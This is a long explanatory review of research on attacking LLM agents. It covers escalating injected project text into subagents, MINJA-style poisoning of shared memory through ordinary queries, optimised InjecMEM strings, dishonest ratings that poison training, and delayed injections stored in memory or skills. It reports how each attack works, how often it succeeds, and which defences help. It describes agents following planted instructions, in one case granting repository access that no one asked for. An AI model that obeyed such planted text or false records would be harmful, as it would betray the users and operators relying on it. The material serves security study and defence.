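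A further experiment shows that models do not always obey text just because it has a high rank. The researchers raised text to the system-effective level by getting the agent to install a custom subagent. When the subagent's instructions stated the malicious behaviour openly, the attack achieved 55 of the 117 combinations of objective and configuration. Claude Code refused every objective, while OpenCode carried out all 13. When the instructions did not reveal the harm, the attack achieved every objective on every harness, with an average success rate of 80.3% per attempt. That average counts only attempts made after the subagent was installed, and installation itself succeeded in 46.2% to 100% of trials.

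The attack does not need delegation either. He and colleagues tested four combinations of harness and feature in which the text returned as a stored goal or a scheduled task. The attack achieved the 13 objectives in all four.

### Does the agent have to make a first mistake?

One could object that these attacks depend on an earlier failure. Outside text gains the rank of a user instruction only if the main agent copies it into a task, a goal or a file. An agent that never took directions from outside text would never copy it this way, so the underlying problem would be ordinary prompt injection.

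The objection is partly right. He et al. write that their attacker does not rely on prompt injection, because every component may behave as its makers configured it. But the main agent delegates the harmful task because text in the project encourages it to. The attacker, not the user, wrote that text, so it is an indirect prompt injection in the usual sense, though the requested action is less alarming.

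The 97.3% figure leaves out this first step. On Claude Code, the text reached user level in only about a third of attempts, but the attack succeeded every time it did, so the success rate per attempt was 31.7%. On Codex, the text reached user level every time. Across the nine configurations, the success rate per attempt averages about 65%, which is the better estimate of an attacker's chances. The 97.3% figure shows how little resistance remains after escalation, and it comes from a small sample of 13 to 15 escalations per configuration.

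A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection if the attacker can try again. He can publish one project and wait for many people's agents to read it. If each attempt has a 31.7% chance of success and the attempts are independent, three agents would give him a 68% chance of at least one success.

The first mistake is also hard to prevent by training, because it looks like competent work. Agents are supposed to delegate clear tasks, save useful notes and follow a project's setup guide. A model that checks for harmful requests may find nothing harmful in a suggestion to delegate. Training models to refuse every such suggestion would make agents less useful on legitimate projects.

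Some escalations need no mistake by the model. In the code review demonstration, the harness followed its own rules and loaded the contributor's file before the model made any decision. In another of Li and colleagues' demonstrations, the user warned Cline that a bug report might contain an injection, and asked it to print any it found without following it. The model recognised the injection and printed it. Cline's harness then treated part of the printed text as a tool request, and wrote the attacker's instructions into a file that it loads at system level. Better training against prompt injection would not have helped, because the model had already detected the attack.

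Neither study shows how often such attacks would succeed in everyday use. He and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the victim's harness builds its input, and their users all gave the agent the same kind of task, setting up an application. That normally involves running the project's own scripts, so a request to run one more does not stand out. An agent asked only to summarise the same files would have less reason to pass a command to a subagent, but He and colleagues did not test how often it would.

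## Poisoning shared memory and training data through normal use

Some agents learn from the people who use them. The harness may save each exchange and show it to the model when a later user asks something similar. The developer may also collect users' ratings and train the next version of the model on them. Either way, one person's ordinary use can change the answers other people get. An attacker doesn't have to put text anywhere unusual, because these systems save exchanges and ratings by design.

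### Past exchanges as worked examples

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, describe agents that save each query q together with R, the reasoning the agent wrote in response. When a new query arrives, the harness finds the k saved queries that most resemble it and places those records in front of it:

(q₁, R₁), (q₂, R₂), …, (qₖ, Rₖ), q

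The model treats the records as worked examples and tends to follow their reasoning. In a hospital, for example, a record might contain a doctor's question about one patient's prescriptions, the agent's plan for finding them and the code it ran. If a nurse later asks about another patient's prescriptions, the model can adapt that plan and code.

The harness usually measures resemblance by turning each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the lists. It compares only the queries, so a record with a normal query and false reasoning can rank as highly as a correct one.

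The examples are most useful when many people contribute to them, which is a reason to give all users one shared memory. But a shared memory also lets one user's exchange influence another user's answer. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) notes more generally that saving and retrieving records more freely improves an agent's performance on long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities to poison the memory.

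### How MINJA gets the agent to write a false record

Dong and colleagues presented MINJA, an attack on agent memory, at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. MINJA's attacker can only ask the agent questions and read its answers, whereas earlier attacks such as AgentPoison required the attacker to be able to put records into the memory directly.

In the paper's patient-record case, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. He needs the agent's memory to contain an ordinary question about A, followed by reasoning that looks up B. He can write the question, but only the agent can write the reasoning, and it wouldn't normally look up B when asked about A.

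The attack closes this gap with "bridging steps", statements at the start of the agent's reasoning that connect the two patients, such as a false claim about where the hospital now keeps A's data. Once the agent has accepted the claim, looking up B is the logical next step. The same claim works for any question about A, so the attacker doesn't need to know what a future user will ask.

To get the agent to write the bridging steps, the attacker adds a hint to his question. The agent repeats the false claim in its reasoning and looks up B, and the harness saves the exchange. But the saved question still contains the hint, which could make the record look suspicious. The hint also makes the question less similar to a genuine one, so the harness is less likely to retrieve the record.

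The attacker therefore shortens the hint over several exchanges. Each time, the harness retrieves his earlier records as examples, which lead the agent to write the bridging steps with less prompting. Eventually he can ask a plain question about A and still get B's data. The resulting record pairs a normal question with false reasoning, so an administrator who reviewed only the saved questions would find nothing wrong.

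When a doctor later asks about A's prescriptions, the harness retrieves the false records, and the agent may follow them and return B's prescriptions. If the doctor is allowed to see both patients' data, the database will not reject the query. The attacker was also allowed to add exchanges to the memory, so this is data poisoning rather than privilege escalation.

### Results on three agents

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on three agents. EHRAgent answers medical questions by writing code that searches a database, and the researchers used it with MIMIC-III and eICU, two collections of real hospital records. RAP shops in Webshop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. The researchers built the third agent, which answers multiple-choice questions from a test called MMLU.

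The attacker tried to swap one patient for another with MIMIC-III, one medication for another with eICU, and one product for another with Webshop. With MMLU, he tried to make the agent answer wrongly whenever a question contained a certain term.

The researchers chose nine victim-target pairs for each combination of agent, model and dataset. For each pair, they sent 15 attack queries shuffled among 50 ordinary ones, then asked 30 new questions about the victim. The MMLU tests used 10 attack queries, 30 ordinary ones and 10 new questions.

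| Agent and model | Dataset | Injection rate | Attack success rate | Change in normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III | 95.6% | 57.0% | −0.7 points |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU | 98.5% | 90.0% | 0.0 points |
| RAP, GPT-4 | Webshop | 96.3% | 77.4% | −1.5 points |
| RAP, GPT-4o | Webshop | 99.3% | 98.9% | −0.7 points |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | MMLU | 100% | 68.9% | −10.0 points |
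| Question answering, GPT-4o | MMLU | 100% | 68.9% | −10.0 points |

On average, 98.2% of injections and 76.8% of attacks succeeded. An injection counted as successful if the agent wrote the false reasoning in response to an attack query. An attack counted as successful if the agent then answered a new question about the victim with reasoning about the target.

Injection is easier because the attacker's queries closely resemble the records he has just created. A later user's question may resemble them less, so the harness may retrieve fewer of them. Both models tested are now old, and GPT-4o, the newer one, was more vulnerable than GPT-4 in the shopping test.

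Normal performance, meaning how well the agent handled questions that did not mention the victim, barely changed in the medical and shopping tests, so an operator who monitored only overall accuracy would probably not notice the attack. The 10-point drop on MMLU is less certain because the researchers checked only ten questions per pair, so one extra mistake lowered the score by that much. They suggest that the malicious records displaced helpful examples. On average, only about 3.2 of the five retrieved records were legitimate.

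### Who shares the memory and who approves the records

MINJA depends on the attacker and the victim sharing a memory. If each user has a separate one, the attacker can poison only the answers he receives. Dong and colleagues reply that he could pose as the victim, for example by taking over the victim's account. But that requires much more access than an ordinary interface provides, and someone who controls a doctor's account may have easier ways to do harm.

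They also say that ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting lets users share their saved memories. The name suggests that the setting is about training on users' data, which is different from putting one user's record directly into another user's input.

The assumption is more plausible for an agent inside one organisation, where colleagues ask similar questions and benefit from each other's records. But the attacker must then be able to log in. A hospital's agent would be exposed to hospital staff and anyone who obtained a staff account, but not to the general public.

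The paper also describes agents that use feedback to decide which exchanges to keep. This offers little protection against MINJA because the person who asks the question also gives the feedback, so an attacker can approve their own false record. In the tests, EHRAgent and the question-answering agent saved every exchange, since their users could not easily tell whether an answer was correct. RAP kept only the shopping tasks it had completed correctly, but the attack succeeded there too.

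### When the memory already holds legitimate records

A new agent has few records, so the attacker's queries face little competition. Dong and colleagues tested this by varying the number of ordinary queries between 25 and 100 while keeping the number of attack queries fixed. The table shows the attack success rates from three victim-target pairs per dataset.

| Dataset | 25 ordinary queries | 50 | 75 | 100 |
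|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, GPT-4 | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| eICU, GPT-4 | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| Webshop, GPT-4o | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

Only the patient-record attack weakened much. The researchers suggest this is because questions in MIMIC-III are short and similar in structure, so records about other patients can displace the malicious ones. An earlier attack on the same memory also reduced a later attack's success rate, from 50% to 30% on one MIMIC-III pair and from 86.7% to 70% on one eICU pair.

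None of the ordinary queries in these tests mentioned the victim, so the tests left out the records most likely to be retrieved instead of the poisoned ones. In a working hospital, staff may already have asked about patient A many times, and the agent's correct answers would be in the memory.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added such records in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They started with six legitimate records, two about the victim and four about general health questions. They then tried 50 versions of the hint on one pair of patients, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

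| Memory before the attack | Attack queries | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six legitimate records | 2 | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six legitimate records | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Six legitimate records were enough to stop most attacks when the harness retrieved three at a time. Sending four attack queries instead of two made almost no difference, because the harness still tended to retrieve the legitimate records. Retrieving more records can make memory more useful, but it also increased the attack success rate because it left more room for malicious ones.

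The two models' resistance had different causes. The harness often did not retrieve the malicious records for GPT-4o-mini. Sunil and colleagues report that Llama accepted nearly all the malicious instructions but followed the pattern of the correct examples.

The attack in this study was also weaker than the original. Sunil and colleagues sent two or four attack queries, while Dong and colleagues sent 15, each with several rounds of shortening. In the example Sunil and colleagues print, the shortened query still names patient B. Their harness compared queries by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, so the extra text made the malicious record a poor match for a plain question about patient A. A full MINJA attack ends with a plain question, which would match much better.

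The original study therefore tested the full attack without legitimate records about the victim in memory, and the re-evaluation tested a reduced attack with such records present. The success rate of the full attack against a memory that already contains the victim's records is still unknown.

How hard an agent's memory is to poison depends more on how many records resemble the question than on how many there are in total. Sunil and colleagues argue that real hospital systems contain millions of records and would be very hard to poison. But a newly admitted patient might have no earlier exchanges in the agent's memory, however long the hospital has used it.

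*SAFE-Mem* (2026) provides some evidence about newer models, using MPBench, a set of attacks on agent memory. GPT-5.6-terra wrote the malicious content to memory in 21.9% of cases, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o-mini. The attacker's claim then appeared in 26.7% of GPT-5.6-terra's answers and 49.8% of GPT-4o-mini's. With an empty memory, the claim appeared in almost no answers.

GPT-5.6-terra gave the attacker's answer more often than it had saved the malicious content. This is possible because the cases shared one store, so an answer could draw on similar content from another case. A model that usually refuses to save malicious content can therefore still be at risk if an attacker poisons the shared memory once. MPBench is a different test from MINJA's, so their results are not directly comparable.

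Poisoning memory through a user's own messages may also be less effective than poisoning it through other sources. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that poisoned memory moved their answers towards the attacker's target in about 55% to 67% of cases. Memory from user input had this effect less often than memory from tools or other agents.

### Checking records before the agent uses them

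Dong and colleagues tried to detect MINJA by having GPT-4o examine each query. They tested a specific instruction to look for claims that one patient's data was under another's number, and a general instruction to flag anything risky.

| Agent and dataset | Attacks flagged, specific instruction | Attacks flagged, general instruction | Ordinary queries flagged, general instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
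| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| RAP, Webshop | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question answering, MMLU | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The specific instruction worked well on the medical agent but detected nothing on the other two, where the attacks contained different claims. The general instruction detected some attacks on all three agents, but it also flagged 68% of the ordinary questions about MIMIC-III. A hospital could write a specific check for its own agent if it knew which false claims to expect.

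The researchers also found the embeddings of malicious and legitimate records too intermixed to separate by similarity. They rejected other defences by argument, without testing them. For example, a harness could trust older records less, but the attacker could then act just before the victim.

Sunil and colleagues tested a more elaborate defence, which gives each record a trust score between 0 and 1. The score depends partly on a model's judgement of whether the agent's code is safe and relevant, and partly on whether the answer matches the correct one in the dataset. A hospital agent in real use would usually have no correct answers to compare with. The harness saves only records with high scores and checks the scores again at retrieval.

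They ran 101 attack queries through this defence with each of two models, each acting as both the agent and its guard. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 records that reached it, including legitimate ones, so nothing entered the memory.

Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151 records and gave each a perfect score, although 54 of them were malicious. The second check would not have removed the malicious records, since it relied on the same scores. The attackers had given plausible reasons for their claims, and the model's confidence in a claim did not indicate whether it was true.

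The researchers suggest comparing such claims with a reference database that cannot be changed. If a query contains a claim that a patient's number has changed, the harness can check the hospital's own register, which a chat user cannot edit.

### An attack that needs only one exchange

MINJA requires many exchanges, which an operator might notice. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that needs only one exchange. The attacker chooses a topic, such as health, and a fixed output for the agent to give when someone later asks about that topic.

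The attacker's message has two parts. The first covers the topic broadly, so that the harness retrieves the record for many different questions. The second is a short string that pushes the model towards the attacker's chosen output. The researchers found this string by automated search, testing it at different positions in long inputs because an attacker cannot predict which other records the harness will retrieve or in what order.

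MINJA gets the model to imitate false examples, whereas InjecMEM exploits the model's reaction to an unusual string. Finding that string requires access to the model's weights, which are available for openly published models but not for closed commercial ones. The victim's agent must also search the same memory that saved the attacker's message, so giving each user a separate memory would block the direct version of this attack too.

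The main tests used MemoryOS, a system that sorts saved conversations by topic, with Qwen2.5-7B as the model. The researchers filled the memory with conversations from 19 subject areas, injected one malicious record, and kept adding conversations on other subjects. They also tested MemGPT, an agent framework that saves conversations and searches them by similarity.

| Memory system | Questions that retrieved the record | Attack success once retrieved | Attack success over all questions |
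|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 46.5% | 76.6% | 35.6% |
| MemGPT | 37.2% | 48.6% | 18.1% |

The researchers prepared the string for MemoryOS and reused it on MemGPT, which arranges retrieved text differently. This may explain some of the difference in the success rates.

The harness retrieved the record less often as the memory grew. On MemoryOS, it retrieved the record for 61.4% of first questions on the topic, but for only 35.4% of the first 50 questions. The record's broad first part slowed this decline. The harness retrieved an ordinary paragraph about the topic for 58.1% of first questions, but for only 8.8% of the first 50.

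Tian and colleagues repeated the test with real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. The attack succeeded overall in 46.0% of health tests and 40.7% of finance tests, measured only on the first question after the injection. The rest of the memory contained no WildChat conversations about the target topic, so the injected content did not have to compete with legitimate records on that topic.

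The string's effect depended heavily on the model. A string prepared on Qwen2.5-7B also worked on a further-trained version of that model, but it failed completely on the 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions. A string prepared on two sizes of Qwen together did work on those versions, with success rates of 36.8% and 64.2% once the harness retrieved the record. A string prepared jointly on Qwen and Mistral had no effect on Llama. An attacker would therefore need to know or guess which model family the agent uses.

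For comparison, the researchers also tried ordinary injected instructions, which never produced the chosen output. This suggests that a direct order loses its effect when it is one of many records in a long input, at least on small models. Plainly worded records can still do harm, as MINJA's do.

Three automated detectors, which examined each record before it reached the model, gave little protection. They reduced the overall attack success rate from 35.6% to between 26.7% and 29.8%. One was a model with only half a billion parameters, and a larger one might have done better.

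Another filter used a small language model to measure how unlikely each text was. At a strict enough setting, it stopped every attack, because the optimised string does not resemble normal writing, but it also blocked 71.8% of legitimate records. The filter would probably be less useful against MINJA, whose final records contain normal questions.

A memory system that summarises conversations before saving them might destroy the string. Tian and colleagues designed the attack for systems that keep the original text, and left this case to future work.

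### Ratings that train the next model

Feedback can also become training data. A user rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer later trains the model to give more answers like the ones people approved. Those ratings then affect everyone who uses the new model, even if users have no shared memory.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied whether one user could teach a model something false by prompting it and rating its answers. The user cannot write the answers, and so has to get the model to produce the false claim before rewarding it.

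He does this by asking the model to choose at random between a normal answer and the false one, then giving a thumbs-up when it chooses the false answer and a thumbs-down otherwise. A roughly even split gives him false answers to reward and leaves room for training to make them more frequent. GPT-5 came close, giving the false answer in 43% of tests.

The user can also add the question he expects other people to ask. Training may then associate the false answer with that question, not only with the request to choose at random.

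The researchers mainly used a training method called KTO, which works with single ratings. Each example consists of a prompt x, an answer y and a rating f, which is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. Training adjusts the model to reduce

L = E[1 − σ(f · β · (r(x, y) − z₀))], where r(x, y) = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability from a fixed reference copy. The ratio r measures how much more likely the answer has become. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. β controls the strength of the adjustment, and z₀ is a baseline for how far the model has moved from the reference copy. E is the average over all examples.

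Training raises r after a thumbs-up and lowers it after a thumbs-down. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true or who rated it, so any protection against dishonest ratings has to come from the developer's choice of examples.

### What 200 dishonest ratings changed

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were poisoned and 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary ratings. They assembled the poisoned examples to simulate a user's activity and did not collect them through a live service.

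They promoted facts about an invented animal, false financial news, and code that skips a security check when it connects to a website. They then tested the model with multiple-choice questions that offered a normal and a poisoned answer, and with open-ended questions.

| Content | Poisoned answer chosen in multiple choice | Poisoned answer given to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 65% | No lasting effect |
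| False financial news | 80.7% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model chose the poisoned answer about the animal in 5% of cases and the false news in 34%. The 65% result for the animal came from ratings that included the expected question. When the ratings left that question out, the rate was 51%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

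The multiple-choice results overstate the danger of false facts, because a person who asks about the stock market doesn't normally offer the model a false headline to choose. On open questions, the model returned to its earlier answers about the animal and the news, even with up to 5,000 examples and up to 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time.

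Insecure code was easier to promote because the model already knew how to write it, so training only had to make it more common. Hillel and colleagues similarly conclude that replacing a model's knowledge is harder than strengthening something it can already do. An attacker with a few hundred ratings may therefore have more success encouraging a bad programming habit than spreading an invented fact.

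The researchers also tested whether honest ratings would dilute the dishonest ones. They combined 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary examples, and the model still chose the false news in 73% of multiple-choice questions. They suggest that ordinary ratings do little to reverse the effect because most concern other subjects. If this is right, the number of dishonest ratings matters more than their share, and having many users would not by itself protect a service. But this test measured only multiple-choice answers, and the weak results on open questions limit what it can show about false facts.

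The attack was much weaker with DPO, another common training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Using the same data about invented animals, the researchers report a rate of 11% for multiple-choice questions, relative to the model before training, and 5% for open ones. They describe the effects as comparable to those of KTO, but KTO's multiple-choice rate was 65%. The results suggest that the weakness is not unique to KTO, though its severity may depend heavily on the training method.

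### Would it work on a commercial model?

Nobody has shown publicly that this attack works on a commercial training process. Hillel and colleagues used open models and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate. They tested GPT-5 only on the first step, to see whether it would vary its answers on request, and did not train it on the resulting ratings.

Some developers do train on feedback from ordinary users. The paper cites OpenAI's 2025 account of sycophancy in GPT-4o, the model's tendency to flatter and agree with people, as an example of the risks of learning from feedback. But that problem did not require an attacker, and it does not show how many dishonest ratings it would take to plant a particular claim.

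Whether such ratings would affect the model depends on details that developers rarely publish. A developer might use only a small sample of ratings, limit how many come from one account, or remove near-identical prompts. It might also combine user ratings with those of paid reviewers, or use them only to measure quality, not for training. A developer that looked for repetition would easily find two hundred ratings of similarly worded requests. The ratings would also be useless if the developer discarded answers that the user had supplied in the prompt.

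The effect of model size is also unknown. Zephyr-7B is far smaller than current commercial models, and its 34% starting rate shows that it already accepted many false headlines. A larger model's existing knowledge might be harder to change, or the model might learn the attacker's pattern from fewer examples. To find out, a developer could add a known number of harmless false ratings to a test copy of its own training data, train a model on it, and ask that model open-ended questions about the planted claim.

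## Content planted now that acts in a later session

MINJA works only if the attacker and the victim share a memory. But an attacker can also reach a private memory by leaving text where the victim's agent will read it, as the shop did when it used its web page to get itself remembered as trustworthy. Suppose a travel company's page gets a woman's assistant to save a note that she prefers the company. A week later she asks for help with a trip, and the assistant recommends the company because of the note, though she never had that preference. By then the page is no longer in the model's input, and its author takes no part in the conversation.

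### Three stages

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide such an attack into three stages:

1. Injection: the agent reads outside content and writes the attacker's claim to a store, where it survives the end of the session.
2. Retrieval: in a later session, the harness puts the stored claim back into the model's input.
3. Use: the model acts on the claim while working on a new task.

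Let I_inj, I_ret and I_use each equal 1 if their stage succeeds and 0 if it fails. The attack works only if I_inj × I_ret × I_use = 1. Over many attempts,

attack success rate = P(injected) × P(retrieved, if injected) × P(used, if retrieved).

Each probability is calculated only from the attempts that passed the previous stage. If an agent saves the claim in 80% of attempts, the harness retrieves half of the saved claims, and the model follows half of the retrieved claims, the attack success rate is 20%.

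### Why tests confined to one session miss it

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies an attack as delayed only if the attacker reaches his goal during a later request, and not during the one in which the agent first reads the planted content.

The agent therefore passes a test that stops after the first request. It also passes a test of the later request alone, because it reads no malicious page or tool result while handling that request.

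The researchers compared delayed attacks with versions that had to succeed within a single request. They used three strategies. The first plants a hidden instruction that takes effect when the user makes a suitable request. The second plants an instruction that first gets the agent to ask the user for details the attacker lacks. The third stores a false fact, such as the wrong product number. The table shows average attack success rates over seven models.

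| Strategy | Single request | Later in the same conversation | Through memory | Through skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction that needs more details | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

The second strategy almost never worked within a single request. In one delayed run, Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a planted note in its skill for location searches. When the simulated user asked for nearby coffee shops, the agent asked her for a collaborator's name and the ID of a private code repository. She supplied both, and the agent gave the collaborator access to the repository, which she had never asked it to do. It then listed the coffee shops.

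Models that resisted immediate attacks did not reliably resist delayed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a hidden instruction in 6.2% of single-request tests and in 92.6% of tests where the instruction had been stored in a skill. Differences in the attack texts may explain some of the gap, since the researchers developed a separate template for each strategy and type of store.

Filters that inspect one conversation at a time can also miss delayed attacks. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, tested four openly available filters on such attacks. The filters detected between 0% and 14.8% of the attacks in the first session, and between 0.4% and 36.2% when the stored text returned in the second.

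### How the studies imitated the delay

Two other studies measured how stored rules and preferences affect later tasks. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the agent's decisions in tasks it otherwise completes correctly. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined which tools an agent chooses and the order in which it uses them. They call an attack on these choices a memory control flow attack.

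All five studies assume the attacker cannot write to the store directly. They differ in how the attacker's text reaches it and in who decides whether the attack succeeded.

| Study | How the text arrives | Where it waits | Models | What judges success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | In a document that the user gives the assistant | Memory | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro | A language model |
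| Li and colleagues | In a tool's output | Conversation, memory or skills | Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.5-Plus, Qwen3.5-Flash, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B | Fixed rules in a program |
| Xie and colleagues | In a request during the first session | Memory, files or data kept by tools | GLM-5.1, GPT-5 mini, MiniMax-M2.7, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Fixed checks where possible, otherwise a language model |
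| Wang and colleagues | In imported content, or in an instruction attributed to a low-ranking colleague | The agent product's own memory | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in OpenClaw and Claude Code | GPT-5 |
| Xu and colleagues | In ordinary conversation with the agent | Memory | GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | A program that examines the tool calls |

Xie and colleagues separated the sessions most clearly. They wrote 486 cases about shopping, travel and finance, and ran each three times. After the first session, they deleted the conversation, kept only the stored data, and gave the agent a harmless request in a new session. Their threat model includes web pages and tool results, but in the experiment the agent received the attacker's text as a request. An agent might save less of the same text after reading it on a web page.

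Li and colleagues built 1,896 cases, including the single-request comparisons. Their main delayed tests used two successive requests, so the "same conversation" column measures a delay between requests but no change of session. They simulated the tools with a language model, which let them test payments and door locks without real consequences.

The judging also varies in reliability. Li and colleagues used fixed rules because they found language models too unreliable at judging long runs. In an independent audit of 100 sampled cases, reviewers who could not see each other's verdicts agreed in 97% of cases on whether the attack had succeeded. Pulipaka and colleagues' judge matched human reviewers in 97.5% of the tests that involved tools. In conversations, where a memory may only bias an answer, agreement was weaker, at 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the *MemHarmBench* tests, GPT-5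 judged both its own runs and Gemini's.

### Where delayed attacks fail

Two of the studies measured each stage separately. Pulipaka and colleagues divided their attacks into those with behaviour goals, which change what the assistant treats as true about the user or recommends to her, and those with agent-action goals, which change how it uses tools. Half of the later tasks were on a subject related to the false memory. The ranges in the table run from the most resistant model to the least resistant.

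| Test | Injected | Retrieved, if injected | Used, if retrieved | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, average | 77.4% | 86.3% | 64.6% | 41.9% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, behaviour goals, related task | 64.2–99.8% | 90–95% | 42–85% | 41.0–73.9% |
| The same goals, unrelated task | 64.2–99.8% | 3–8% | 0–6% | 0–1.0% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, agent-action goals, related task | 6.5–97.0% | 94–98% | 60–89% | 3.0–66.0% |
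| The same goals, unrelated task | 6.5–97.0% | 13–18% | 6–17% | 0–5.0% |

In the first row, injection and use fail about equally often. Out of 100 attempts, roughly 23 fail to store the text, 11 store text that is not retrieved, and 24 store text that is retrieved but does not change what the agent does. Most failed injections (71.3%) were explicit refusals. In most failed retrievals (79.4%), the agent never searched its memory. When retrieved text had no effect, the most common reason (52.7%) was that the agent kept to the criteria it already had.

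The models behind the average also differed widely. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 saved the attacker's content in only 37.0% of attempts but acted on it every time it returned. Llama 3.1 8B saved it in 96.3% of attempts and acted on 39.6% of what returned. Attacks succeeded at fairly similar rates, 34.6% for GLM-5.1 and 28.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but a test that measured only whether the content was saved would have made GLM-5.1 look far safer.

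In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, retrieval of the false memory was the attacker's main obstacle when the later task was unrelated to it, but hardly mattered when the task was related. A delayed attack can therefore work in a task that has nothing to do with the original web page, but the task usually has to concern the same subject as the planted claim. For example, a false preference for a travel company is unlikely to affect a request to fix a spreadsheet.

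### What an assistant will write to its memory

The attacker has to get the assistant to store his claim as if it were a fact about the user. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for wording that would do this reliably. They had a model propose versions and then, in a second role, explain why some had failed. They then used the best version unchanged on 700 new combinations of document and goal, so an attacker would not have to tailor the text to each victim.

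The search made a large difference on some models. An older method, which hides the instruction in a fake user review, planted behaviour memories in 3.0% of attempts on GPT-5.4, 4.2% on GPT-5.5 and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It already worked in 62% to 79% of attempts on the other three models.

The next table gives injection rates for assistants that write their own memories. The first two columns show the optimised attack without defences. The last column shows one group of agent-action goals, in which the memory is meant to help the attacker hijack a system or exploit its resources.

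| Model | Behaviour goals, no defence | All agent-action goals, no defence | System-hijacking goals, pooled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 14.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 36.3% |

The last column is lower because it pools three versions of the attack and five defence settings, including weak attacks and strong defences. It does not describe any particular assistant. No hijacking took place in these runs. GPT-5.4 saved a memory with the attacker's meaning in 263 of 750 runs (35.1%), but it would still have had to retrieve and use that memory for the attack to work.

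The pooled figures are more useful for comparing attackers' goals. On all six models, memories meant to sabotage operations or hijack systems were easier to plant than those meant to steal data. For GPT-5.4, the success rates were 37.6% for sabotage and 26.1% for data theft.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model. When it saved no memory for an agent-action goal, it explicitly refused or identified the content as untrusted in 61.2% of cases, whereas the other models mostly ignored the instruction and carried on with the task. The harness also affected the result, as GPT-5.5's injection rate fell when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tools of a Claude or Gemini assistant.

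The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of the live ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi websites. They planted the memory in 24 cases on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude and 22 on Kimi. The results confirm that real products can store such memories, but they don't show how often a new attack would work, because these attacks had already succeeded in the laboratory.

Some assistants use a separate program, a memory manager, to review the conversation afterwards and select what to save. In the study, the manager received only the user's question and the assistant's answer, not the attacker's document, so the false claim could reach memory only if it appeared in the answer. This separation reduced injection but did not prevent it. For agent-action goals, the injection rate fell from 97.0% to 61.5% on GPT-5.4 and from 88.5% to 82.5% on DeepSeek.

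The result also depended on the manager. Across the same conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the attacker's claim in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%. The more cautious managers often saved nothing.

Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when a model summarised each exchange before saving it. Summarising reduced the injection rate from 97.2–100% to 61.1–63.9%, but every preference that remained in the summary still changed the agent's later choice of tool.

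In *MemHarmBench*, agents kept the attacker's rule in 75% to 92% of tests that used imported content. The first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt the workflow rules in the material, and the researchers prompted it once more if it saved nothing. An outsider could normally expect lower retention, because a user who only wants a summary would take neither step.

### What comes back, and for how long

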